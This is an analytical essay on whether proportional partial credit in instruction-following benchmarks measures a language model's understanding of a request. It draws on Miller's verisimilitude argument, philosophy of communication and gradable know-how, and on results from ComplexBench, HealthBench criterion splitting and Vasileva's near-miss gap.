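Only two of the eight possible replies score differently under the two lists: the French reply that is otherwise American and the one that is French throughout. That is still enough to reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two models each answer 30 percent of prompts in French and the rest perfectly. In its French replies, the first model keeps dollars and US dates, while the second uses French currency and dates. The fixed list gives the first model 0.90 and the second 0.70, and the matching list gives them 0.70 and 0.90. Both models have a joint satisfaction rate of 0.70.

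All-or-nothing credit doesn't change because it depends only on whether the reply meets the whole specification. Write $e$, $d$ and $u$ for the verdicts on English, dollars and US dates, and $m$ and $a$ for those on matching currency and matching dates. Then

$$e \cdot d \cdot u = e \cdot m \cdot a$$

If the reply is in French, both sides are 0. If it is in English, matching the language means using dollars and US dates, so $m = d$ and $a = u$. The same holds for any two lists of requirements that the same answers fully satisfy.

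If a rule gives partial credit from the pattern of verdicts alone, some rewriting of the requirements will change its scores, even though the same answers still satisfy the whole list. Take any two patterns that each contain at least one "no". The requirements can be rewritten so that answers with either pattern get the other pattern's verdicts, while all other answers keep theirs. The same answers satisfy the new list in full, but if the rule scores the two patterns differently, the answers that produced them swap scores. A rule that is unaffected by every such change must therefore give all incomplete answers the same score. This applies to convex credit as much as to proportional credit.

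The invariance assumes that the checker's verdicts are correct. In practice, a finer division gives the checker more chances to reject a perfect answer by mistake. The joint rate also depends on whether a message that asks for two things, such as a translation and the time in Lima, counts as one request or two.

### Are some divisions more natural?

Most of the lists that this argument allows would be absurd to use, so the obvious reply is that some divisions are better than others. Philosophers who defend this reply to Miller hold that words like "hot" and "rainy" pick out real properties, while "Minnesotan" lumps unrelated conditions together. Britton argues in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties* that only a substantive metaphysical account of which properties are identical can solve the problem. A standard objection is that we would then need to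 know which properties are real before we could estimate how close any theory is to the truth. Defenders can answer that evidence, such as which properties enter into causal relations, may also bear on which properties are real.

The reply is weaker for the shop example than for the weather example, because "Use the currency that matches the language" is a sensible instruction rather than a strange compound. A shop with customers in two countries might well give it.

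Tichý gave Miller a different reply in 1978, and Graham Oddie developed a related argument in 1987. Both denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. The report of cold, rainy and windy weather is one step from the truth in one vocabulary, while the supposedly equivalent report is three steps away in the other. If these distances partly define a possibility, the two reports can't mean the same thing, and scoring them differently is not a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply unsatisfying on its own, because people who use different vocabularies in the same circumstances could reach opposite conclusions about who is close to the truth, and nothing would settle which conclusion is right.

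This argument is hard to apply to a model's responses, because the same French text with a dollar sign can be scored against either list. Someone could still say that the two lists express different requests, because they differ about what counts as a near miss. A benchmark would then need to know which request the user made, and a description of the perfect answer doesn't include that information.

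The user's reasons might. If the shop's accounting software can process only dollars, a French reply in dollars is better than a French reply in euros. If customers mainly need a reply that is consistent, the opposite may be true. This connects Miller's argument to preferential independence, the condition that the ranking of outcomes on some requirements doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the shop values English, dollars and US dates separately and adds up their values. On the matching list, its preferences are no longer independent. It wants the currency to match when the reply is in English, but wants a mismatch when the reply is in French, since only a mismatch gives it dollars. In symbols, with 1 for yes and 0 for no,

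$$d = 1 - e - m + 2em$$

and the term $2em$ can't be split into separate contributions from $e$ and $m$. So if the worth of a reply is a sum on the fixed list and the currency carries any weight, it isn't a sum on the matching list.

This is the most useful version of the claim that some divisions are better, because researchers can test it by asking users which of two faulty answers they prefer. Its drawback is that the right list of requirements depends on preferences the request may not mention, so two users who send identical requests may need different lists.

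### Following the developer's wording

A simpler answer is to use the division already made by the person who wrote the request. If the developer wrote "in English, in dollars, with US dates", the request has those three parts. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) does this by tying every item on a model-written checklist to a verbatim quotation from the task. It also fixes the checklist before anyone sees how an agent performed, so nobody can adjust the parts to favour a particular result.

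Quotations are a good safeguard against invented requirements, but they don't settle how finely to divide the text. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning with 74 to 170 items per scenario, turns the order to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" into two items, where the word "and" suggests the division. The division is less obvious in the hotel prompt, which asks for "10 one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers". That phrase contains a number, a length, a subject and a condition on the customers. The shop could also have written "Reply as you would to an American customer", which covers language, currency and dates without a separate clause for each.

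Small changes in wording would then have a large effect on the score. Two developers who want exactly the same replies could phrase their requests differently, one like the fixed list and the other like the matching list, and a model would get 2/3 from one of them and nothing from the other for the same French text. That may be right if the phrasing reflects what each developer would accept as second best, but people often choose a phrasing because it is short. Some requirements also have no wording to follow. The most valued items in *MA-Bench*, for example, are planning judgments that appear in none of its documents.

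### Parts of a command

Philosophers have also tried to say in general when one content is part of another. *Compliance and Command III* extends Kit Fine's earlier theory of commands, which centers on exact compliance. An action that complies exactly with a command includes nothing irrelevant to carrying it out. Posting a letter complies exactly with "Post the letter", but posting it and buying a newspaper does not. On Fine's account, roughly, one command is part of another if every way of complying exactly with the larger command includes a way of complying exactly with the smaller one, and every way of complying exactly with the smaller one is included in some way of complying exactly with the larger.

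This rules out many unwanted consequences. Every reply in English is also "in English or in verse", but no way of complying exactly with "Reply in English" includes writing in verse, so the disjunction isn't part of that command. Stephen Yablo reaches a similar result in *Aboutness* (2014) by requiring that a part of a statement follow from it without introducing new subject matter. The disjunction fails that requirement because it introduces verse.

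Fine's definition also seems to settle the case of the two lists in favor of the fixed one. Writing in French and using euros is one way to make the currency match the language. No way of complying with "English, dollars, US dates" includes that, so "use the matching currency" isn't part of the command.

But this result depends on treating the choice of dollars or euros as basic. If the basic choice is instead whether to match, one way to use dollars is to write in French and not match. No way of complying with the matching list includes that combination, so "Use dollars" isn't part of the command. The theory determines the parts once the basic actions are given, but Miller asked how to choose the basic actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine himself has endorsed a reply like Tichý's.

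The theory doesn't remove overlap either. Every way of writing ten hotel reviews includes writing one, and writing one is included in some way of writing ten, so "include hotel reviews" presumably counts as part of the request. But adding up the scores for overlapping parts counts some of the work twice, just as adding the weight of a hand to the weight of its fingers counts the fingers twice. Proportional credit therefore needs a list of parts that don't overlap, as well as a test for what is a part.

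When a requirement is conditional, the scorer must choose how to count it if its condition isn't met. Fine observes that what we prescribe may depend "on how else the agent has acted", and the language of a reply is an example. Suppose the shop asks for a reply in English and adds two conditional requirements: if the reply is in English, use dollars, and if it is in English, use US dates. The same replies as before satisfy the request completely. A French reply breaks the first requirement, and the other two don't apply. Every French reply scores 2/3 if we count those two as met, 0/3 if we count them as failed, as ComplexBench would if they depended on the language, and 0/1 if we leave them out.

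### Lists written by experts and models

The appeal to the developer's wording works best when the requirements were written first, as in IFEval, where Zhou and colleagues attached requirements to base prompts and then had a model rephrase the result. In InFoBench's easy set, experts divided up instructions from an earlier collection, so the questions reflect their reading of someone else's request. Two experts had to agree that each question was atomic, but they could both have accepted a different set of atomic questions. A model that writes its own checklist has no better information about what the user would accept as second best. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* notes that such checklists vary in how finely they divide a task, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that the right level of detail depends on the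 task and that finer division isn't always better.

Models also disagree about what counts as a single requirement. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models look for faults in the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Each model flagged between 11.4 and 29.6 percent of the criteria as bundling several requirements. The models agreed little on which criteria had each type of fault, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type. Judging answers against the criteria seems to be easier than judging the criteria themselves, since the same models agreed closely on whether answers met them, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88.

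Dixit and Hosseini then measured how much the division matters. They took each criterion that listed several items and split it into separate criteria that shared its points equally, so one worth 6 points with three items became three worth 2 points each. The same judging model graded the same answers before and after. These are the changes in points, where the ranges cover different models and judges:

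| Type of criterion | Conversations with a split criterion | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| "All of the following" | +18.9 | +2.7 |
| "At least one of the following" | −8.2 to −15.9 | −3.1 to −6.0 |

The two rows measure different things. Splitting "all of the following" adds partial credit without changing the specification, so the 18.9-point gain comes entirely from the division. Splitting "at least one of the following" changes the specification, because an answer then needs every alternative to get full marks. In 52 of the 219 such criteria that the researchers could examine in detail, the answer had met exactly one alternative, which was enough under the original wording. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the physicians may have intended this wording. Their general advice to split bundled requirements is therefore sound for "all of" but risky for alternatives, where it would penalise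 an answer that met the original criterion.

The direction of the change also depends on whether criteria award or deduct points. On MentalHealthBench, where 53 percent of the "at least one of" criteria were penalties, splitting every bundle raised most models' scores, by up to 1.75 points. On LiveMedBench, a third medical benchmark, splitting changed scores by less than one point, even in the cases that contained a split criterion.

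Splitting requirements did not change the ranking of models. Six models kept the same order on HealthBench Professional under two different judges, and four did so on MentalHealthBench. The models' scores moved by similar amounts, and none of the 15 gaps between pairs of models on HealthBench Professional changed significantly.

This is a mild test because the new questions share the original points, so the bundle keeps its total weight. In an unweighted list such as InFoBench's, each new question would also add weight. Suppose the shop divides "valid JSON" into correct brackets, correct quotation marks and correct commas, and these cover everything that matters. If the three share the original quarter of the score, E, which the software still can't read because of its missing bracket, rises from 0.75 to 0.92, while D stays at 0.75. If each becomes a full requirement, both score 5/6, or 0.83.

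The method used to divide a text into claims can also affect scores for factual accuracy. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods to the same set of biographies and found that FActScore, the share of claims that a reference source supports, differed from one method to another. The paper recommends trusting the score from the best method, which requires some way of judging the division independently of the score. That can be difficult because a measure of quality can also depend on the division. In an experiment in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, merging criteria made the remaining ones look more relevant to the task.

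*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) comes closer to testing how stable a ranking is. It randomly divides the criteria for each prompt into two halves, ranks the same answers by each half and measures how well the rankings agree. On all four datasets, they agreed better when the score used statistical estimates of how each criterion behaves than when it added up the points. But both halves come from the same list, so a bias in how its writer divided the request would affect both. A stronger test would have different people divide the same prompts independently, then compare how their lists rank the same models.

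## Whether understanding a specification comes in degrees that add up

Even if everyone divides the shop's request into the same four requirements, we need some notion of what it means to partly understand a speaker before we can treat a proportional score of 0.75 as the degree to which a model understood the request. Philosophers of communication have mostly tried to say when communication succeeds, and they mention partial success only in passing.

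### Partial success in theories of communication

Grice's condition for success, that the hearer recognises the speaker's intention, is either met or not. But Grice also separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice asks Bill whether he wants to go to the cinema, and Bill answers that he has to work. Someone who gathers that Bill has to work, but misses that he is turning Alice down, has understood something. It would be odd to call this 50 percent success, because the refusal is the answer to Alice's question.

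A hearer could also recognise that the shop wants JSON but miss that the phone number must stay out. A follower of Grice could say that the shop had one intention, which the hearer failed to recognise, or that it had four, of which the hearer recognised three. The first description corresponds to all-or-nothing credit and the second to proportional credit. Grice's condition doesn't determine which is right, and the choice resembles the earlier one of whether a request has a single condition of satisfaction. Neither rule fits his account exactly, because he was concerned with recognition and the verdicts record compliance.

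In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Donald Davidson argues that a speaker and hearer must share an interpretation. The title comes from Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". People understand such slips even though the words usually mean something else. Davidson therefore distinguishes the hearer's "prior theory", how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker, from the "passing theory", how the hearer actually interprets the utterance. The speaker intends the hearer to use a particular passing theory, and understanding is complete only if the hearer does.

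Davidson notes in brackets that communication has degrees of success, because much may be right although something is wrong, but he sets the point aside as irrelevant to his argument. His account makes such degrees hard to count, since a hearer who gives a word a new meaning has to carry that meaning into everything that follows from it. Suppose the shop writes "Put the reference first, repeat the reference at the end and include no other reference." A hearer who takes "reference" to mean the customer's account number, when the shop meant the order number, will break all three requirements through one misreading.

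He does suggest that two people have the same language to the extent that they tend to converge on passing theories, and that the relative frequency of convergence could measure this. If we count only complete convergence, the measure has the same form as the joint satisfaction rate, because each occasion counts either fully or not at all and only the rate over many occasions comes in degrees.

Pagin defends the view, which he calls classical and finds in Locke and Frege, that success in communication depends on how the hearer's thought relates to the speaker's. If the two thoughts must have the same content, success is all-or-nothing. If similar content is enough, success can come in degrees, but similarity needn't be measured by the share of parts that match. "At most 50 words" and "at least 50 words" differ by one word, yet only an answer of exactly 50 words satisfies both. Philosophers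 also disagree about whether similarity is the right standard. Many use Loar's case of the stockbroker on television to argue that speaker and hearer must think of the man in similar ways. *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* calls this view extremely popular and argues against it.

A hearer can probably understand a speaker without sharing many of the speaker's beliefs. Kotatko (2000), in *Mutual Beliefs and Communicative Success*, treats communication as successful when the audience's interpretation matches the speaker's intention, and finds that this requires only modest agreement in belief. A model can understand that it must leave out the phone number without knowing why the shop wants this. Kotatko also argues that this account doesn't cover every kind of communication.

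Benchmarks come closest to a view of communication that does not require mutual understanding. Hernández Conde argues in *An expectation based view of human communication* that success depends on how the exchange ends, judged by what the speaker expected and how the hearer publicly responded. If the shop expects an order that its software can process, answer D, with its 60 words, is a success and answer E, with its missing bracket, is a failure. Proportional credit gives the two answers the same score, and so does all-or-nothing credit. All-or-nothing credit fits this view only if the speaker expects every requirement to be met and regards anything less as a failure.

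None of these theories alone implies that understanding is a sum of parts. Proportional credit fits them only if an intention, interpretation or thought divides into separate parts of equal importance.

### Knowing part of something and knowing it better

Work on knowledge offers a better model for proportional credit. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a boy can have partial knowledge of the counties of England if he knows some and not others, but he can't have partial knowledge that Sussex is a county, because he either knows that fact or doesn't.

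Pavese (2017), in *Know-How and Gradability*, starts from this passage and distinguishes two ways people speak of knowing how to do something by degrees. One is quantitative, as when Carla knows in part how to fix the sink. The other is qualitative. Suppose each student in a mathematics class has found exactly one way to solve a problem. They all know how to solve it to the same extent, but if Mary's method is the most elegant, she knows how to solve it better than the rest.

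Pavese argues that knowledge itself remains all-or-nothing in both cases. In *Gradable know-how*'s summary of her analysis, the degrees come from the number or the quality of the practical answers that someone knows to a question. Variation in number isn't confined to skills, since a person can also know in part where to find good groceries. It seems just as natural to say that a model knows in part what the shop wants.

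If a hearer either understands each requirement or doesn't, the degree of understanding is the share of requirements understood. That share doesn't measure how well the hearer understands each one. Two clerks may know the same three requirements, while only one realises that "no phone number" also applies to a number in the delivery notes. *Gradable know-how* argues that people also differ in how reliably they would carry out a task. A single answer can't reveal that difference, because a clerk who leaves out the number nine times in ten will usually get the same verdict as one who always leaves it out.

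A list of counties is also more settled than a list of requirements, which people can divide in different ways, as Miller's argument showed. And someone can know all the counties without knowing how they are related, while several philosophers hold that understanding a subject takes more than knowing separate facts. For Catherine Elgin, understanding is a grasp of a whole body of information, and it can vary in breadth, depth and how well a person judges which facts matter most. Christoph Kelp measures understanding by its distance from knowledge that is complete and as well connected as possible. Christoph Baumberger separates several dimensions of understanding, including how well a person grasps the theory they use to make sense of a subject.

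All three were writing about subjects such as a period of history or a field of science. Their accounts also give a reason to doubt that counting understood clauses is enough when a request has exceptions, conditions and priorities, because these connect the clauses to one another. That reason carries little weight for a request to write a 50-word text without commas, which has hardly any connections to grasp.

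### The additive argument

The case for reading proportional credit as a degree of understanding has three premises:

1. To understand a specification is to understand its requirements.
2. A hearer can understand each requirement without understanding the others.
3. An answer that meets a requirement shows that the hearer understood it.

The share of requirements met is then supposed to measure how far the hearer understood the whole. The premises as stated don't quite support this conclusion. The third must also hold in reverse, so that a missed requirement shows a failure to understand. Otherwise the share gives only a minimum for how much the hearer understood. The requirements also have to count equally, unless the score assigns them weights.

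### Knowing every part but not the priorities

Against the first premise, suppose the shop adds a fifth requirement, that the JSON must list every item in the order. Two clerks, Anna and Ben, know all five requirements and give identical answers until a customer orders 40 different items, which can't fit into 50 words. Anna leaves items out to stay under the limit, while Ben lists them all and goes over it. Both score 4/5, since each breaks one requirement. But if the shop uses the file to pack the parcel and set the limit only to keep files tidy, Ben has understood something that Anna has not.

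A defender of the premise could list the priority as a sixth requirement, to keep every item if the two conflict. But five requirements make ten pairs, each of which could conflict. Ordinary orders contain no conflicts, so the extra requirements would never apply to them, and a checker would either mark them as met automatically or leave them out.

The defender could also say that the shop never mentioned a priority, so it isn't part of what the shop meant. On Grice's account this is a good reply. Anna may have understood the request perfectly and just not known enough about the shop's business. The reply doesn't work when the request states the priority, for example "Above all, don't leave anything out." Anyone who missed the words "above all" has misunderstood the request, even if they can recite the five requirements.

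Some of the impossible prompts in Vasileva's test ban a letter and also require words that contain it, which forces a choice like Anna's. The models nearly always broke the ban. They included the required words in 73 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, and obeyed the ban in at most 7 percent. This preference held when she added as many as six other requirements. She didn't tell the models which rule mattered more, so their consistency could just as easily come from a habit of including named words as from a judgement about what a user would want. If a request contained only those two rules, a model would score 1/2 for following either one.

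### Parts that make sense only together

The second premise is plausible for requirements such as "use no commas" and "write at least 300 words". It's less plausible for "otherwise, write in Chinese", which nobody can understand without the condition before it. ComplexBench contains many requests of this kind, such as one in which the language of the response depends on whether a painting contains an animal.

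A correct answer to one such request is weak evidence that the model understood the condition, because the model may always take the first option. Wen and colleagues found that in requests with two branches, their annotators had made the first branch correct about 70 percent of the time, so they wrote more versions until each position was correct equally often. They also grouped requests that differ only in the condition, such as one about the *Mona Lisa* and one about a painting called *Galloping Horse*.

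Their coherent test gives credit for a group only if the model answers every request in it correctly. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the answer to request $i$ passes all its questions and 0 otherwise, with $N$ requests in $K$ groups. The ordinary score and the coherent score are

$$\text{ordinary} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{coherent} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\prod_{i \,\in\, \text{group } k} s_i$$

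Suppose each group has two requests and the only possible mistake is to take the wrong branch:

| | Requests passed | Groups passed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the condition | 100% | 100% |
| Picks a branch at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always takes the first branch | 50% | 0% |

The coherent score separates the last two models, and it brings both further below the model that follows the condition.

In 2024, GPT-4 passed only 14.9 percent of the groups with nested choices, where one condition is inside another, and the smaller models passed none. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4 may have understood the conditions in more than 14.9 percent of groups, because a group fails if the model breaks one unrelated rule, even if it takes the right branch every time. A model that answered each request perfectly 53 percent of the time, independently, would pass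 14.9 percent of groups of three. To isolate understanding of the condition, a test could require consistency only in which branch the model takes.

Wen and colleagues also observe that on requests with a single choice, stronger models' scores drop less when the coherent test replaces the ordinary one, which they attribute to a better understanding of the choice. Arithmetic alone could produce this pattern. If each group had two requests with independent results, a model that passes 90 percent of requests would pass 81 percent of groups and lose 9 points, while one that passes 70 percent of requests would pass 49 percent and lose 21.

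Other results from ComplexBench give some reason to think that handling a list of requirements and handling the structure that connects them are different abilities. Qwen1.5-72B trailed GPT-4 by less than one point on plain lists (87.3 against 88.1 percent), but by about 13 points on requests that combine choices with chains of tasks (54.6 against 67.5 percent), although the benchmark's dependency rule widens this second gap.

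Splitting the requests into steps didn't help either. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the steps one at a time, its overall score fell from 68.2 to 65.2 percent, and its score on the most deeply nested choices fell from 47.5 to 41.1 percent. They suspect that errors accumulated from one step to the next. If so, the result isn't direct evidence against the second premise, since a model can understand each step and still build on an earlier mistake.

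### Luck, habit and near misses

The third premise has the most obvious counterexamples. A model that always writes short answers will meet a word limit even if it never registered the limit. Other answers comply with a rule in a way nobody could have wanted. One of Vasileva's requirements is a given number of code blocks, and 82.4 percent of the answers that passed contained only empty ones, including every passing answer from GPT-5.5, the strongest model she tested. GPT-5.5 may well have recognised that a user would want code in the blocks, but the "yes" verdict is not evidence that it did.

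Failures are just as ambiguous. Pavese remarks that a baseball coach may know much more than a player about how to close out a game and still not know how to do it as well. In the same way, a model may know exactly what a 50-word limit requires and still write 52 words. Suppose two models each answer three requests with different limits:

| Stated limit | Words written by model P | Words written by model Q |
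|---|---|---|
| At most 50 | 52 | 52 |
| At most 100 | 103 | 55 |
| At most 200 | 204 | 53 |

P fails all three times and Q passes twice. Yet P's answers follow the limit closely, while Q seems to write about 50 words whatever the limit is. Partial credit for near misses wouldn't correct this, because Q would still get full marks on the second and third requests. The evidence that P understood the limit comes from how its answers change when the limit changes, and scoring each answer separately misses that.

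We can work out how much luck and poor execution distort the share. Let $u$ be the share of requirements that a model understood, $a$ the chance that it meets a requirement it understood, and $b$ the chance that it meets one it didn't. The expected share met, $m$, is

$$m = a\,u + b\,(1-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

The same score of 0.75 can then correspond to very different degrees of understanding:

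| Chance of meeting a requirement if understood ($a$) | Chance if not understood ($b$) | Share understood ($u$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 39% |

The third premise assumes that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. Researchers could estimate $b$ by removing a requirement from the prompt and checking how often the answers meet it anyway. Estimating $a$ is harder, because they would need to know independently which requirements the model had understood.

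### Vasileva's near-miss gap

Vasileva tries to separate understanding from execution. For each type of requirement, she subtracts the pass rate from the average graded score and calls the difference the comprehension-maintenance gap. She takes a large gap to mean that models understood the requirement but couldn't keep to it for the whole answer.

| Requirement | Pass rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
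| Use no word twice | 28% | 50 |
| Keep every word within a range of lengths | 47% | 50 |
| Avoid a given letter | 51% | 49 |
| Include given words | 80% | 2 |
| Describe a scene in JSON | 68% | 0.2 |

But an answer can nearly meet a requirement that its writer has never seen. The banned letters in her test rank between fifth and fifteenth in frequency, and each such letter makes up roughly 2 to 7 percent of ordinary English text. If the graded score is the share of letters that comply, a writer unaware of the ban would score at least 93 percent and almost always break it.

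The problem is clearer in a requirement that Vasileva tried and rejected, which was that models alternate short and long words. In one version, the average graded score was 54 percent although no answer passed. By her estimate, words of two to five letters make up about 65 percent of English. If the graded score is the share of words that fit the pattern, with five letters as the dividing line, ordinary text would score about 50 percent, because about 65 percent of the words in the "short" positions would fit and about 35 percent of those in the "long" positions. So nearly all of the gap between the graded score and the pass rate could have arisen without any understanding.

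The small gaps are no easier to interpret. A JSON description gets almost no credit unless it is entirely right, so a model that understood the task but left out a bracket would score about the same as one that understood nothing. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the model and how each checking program awards partial credit.

Vasileva finds that requirements with larger gaps tend to suffer more as lists get longer (a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope of the pass rate). She takes this to show that sustained attention runs out. But a rule that applies to every word offers many chances to fail, and its partial score stays high when only a few words break it, which could explain both the gap and the decline. The pattern also has clear exceptions. On lists of eight or more, the letter ban kept 95 percent of its original pass rate and a ban on repeating any pair of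 words kept 86 percent, despite gaps of 49 and 40 points.

If models understood the letter ban and then lost track of it, their first mistakes should usually come late. But 71 percent of the violations that Vasileva counted as genuine came in the first fifth of the answer. A writer who ignored the ban would produce roughly the same pattern, since a letter that makes up 3 percent of a text has an even chance of appearing within the first 23 letters. The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 Pro's first violation typically came 44 percent of the way through, which fits her account better, but it had only 34 such failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro's typically came 1 percent of the way through, partly because the programs sometimes checked its reasoning as well as its answer.

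Her most detailed analysis of a single prompt also counts against using graded scores to measure comprehension. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words, noticed errors and revised. Its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so only one of the three pairs matched, and the response scored 0.33. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences, then repeated the first three in reverse order, and scored 1.0.

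Vasileva calls Llama's approach the "dumber" strategy, but a model that repeats its sentences in exactly the right order has probably registered the pattern too, so Llama may not have understood less. The case does show that a model can state a requirement in its reasoning and still get a third of the marks.

The best evidence for Vasileva's distinction is in what the models wrote. In an earlier version of the test, some models avoided the letter "j" throughout an essay, then used it in a note saying they had avoided it. This accounted for 78 percent of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the letter ban. In the final version, which usually checks only the marked answer, 23 percent of the 5,267 failures on the ban came from a refusal that explained the difficulty or from a restatement of the rule. A model that states a rule correctly has at least registered it. So a model can fail a requirement it understands,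 as Vasileva says, but the near-miss gap doesn't show how often this happens.

To make the gap more informative, she could compare graded scores with and without the requirement in the prompt. If essays score 95 percent when the prompt has no letter ban and 99 percent when it has one, only the four-point difference is evidence that the models registered the ban.

### When adding is a fair approximation

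The additive argument is strongest for lists of simple, unrelated requirements. "Use no commas" and "highlight three titles" are each clear on their own, rarely conflict and need no explanation of how they fit together. If someone grasps only one, it's reasonable to say they understood half of the instructions. IFEval's prompts and Vasileva's random combinations are mostly of this kind.

A defender can also argue that understanding may add up even where usefulness doesn't. The shop can't use an order number inside broken JSON, so its preferences violate preferential independence. But a clerk can understand that the order number must be there without knowing what JSON is. So the strongest objection to adding up an answer's worth doesn't apply to adding up how much of the request the clerk understood.

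Nor do a few connections between requirements make the sum useless. Suppose that grasping the connections makes up a fraction $c$ of understanding the whole, and let $g$ be the degree to which a hearer grasps them. If $u$ is again the share of requirements understood, the degree of understanding is

$$U = (1-c)\,u + c\,g$$

The share $u$ then differs from $U$ by $c\,|u-g|$, which is at most $c$. If connections make up a tenth of understanding a request, the simple count is off by at most ten percentage points. For a request made of nested conditions, $c$ may be so large that the count is a poor estimate of $U$. The formula is a simplification, because it treats the connections as one more part to add.

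Vasileva's finding that failures are nearly independent gives this defence less support than it might seem to, because models that understood every requirement but made random errors in carrying them out would fail independently even if the requirements were closely related in meaning.

Even where understanding does add up, a benchmark measures the share of requirements met, $m$, and not the share understood, $u$. The formula for $m$ is linear in $u$, so if two models have the same $a$ and $b$, the one that understood more will have the higher expected score. Ranking models by proportional credit requires no more than equal $a$ and $b$, which might hold for two models of similar skill but is unlikely to hold between a weak model and a strong one, or between versions of a model before and after training. Suppose a model understands 90 percent of requirements and meets 40 percent of the others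 by luck. If training raises its success on the requirements it understands from 80 to 89 percent, its score rises from 76 to 84 percent, although it understands no more than before.
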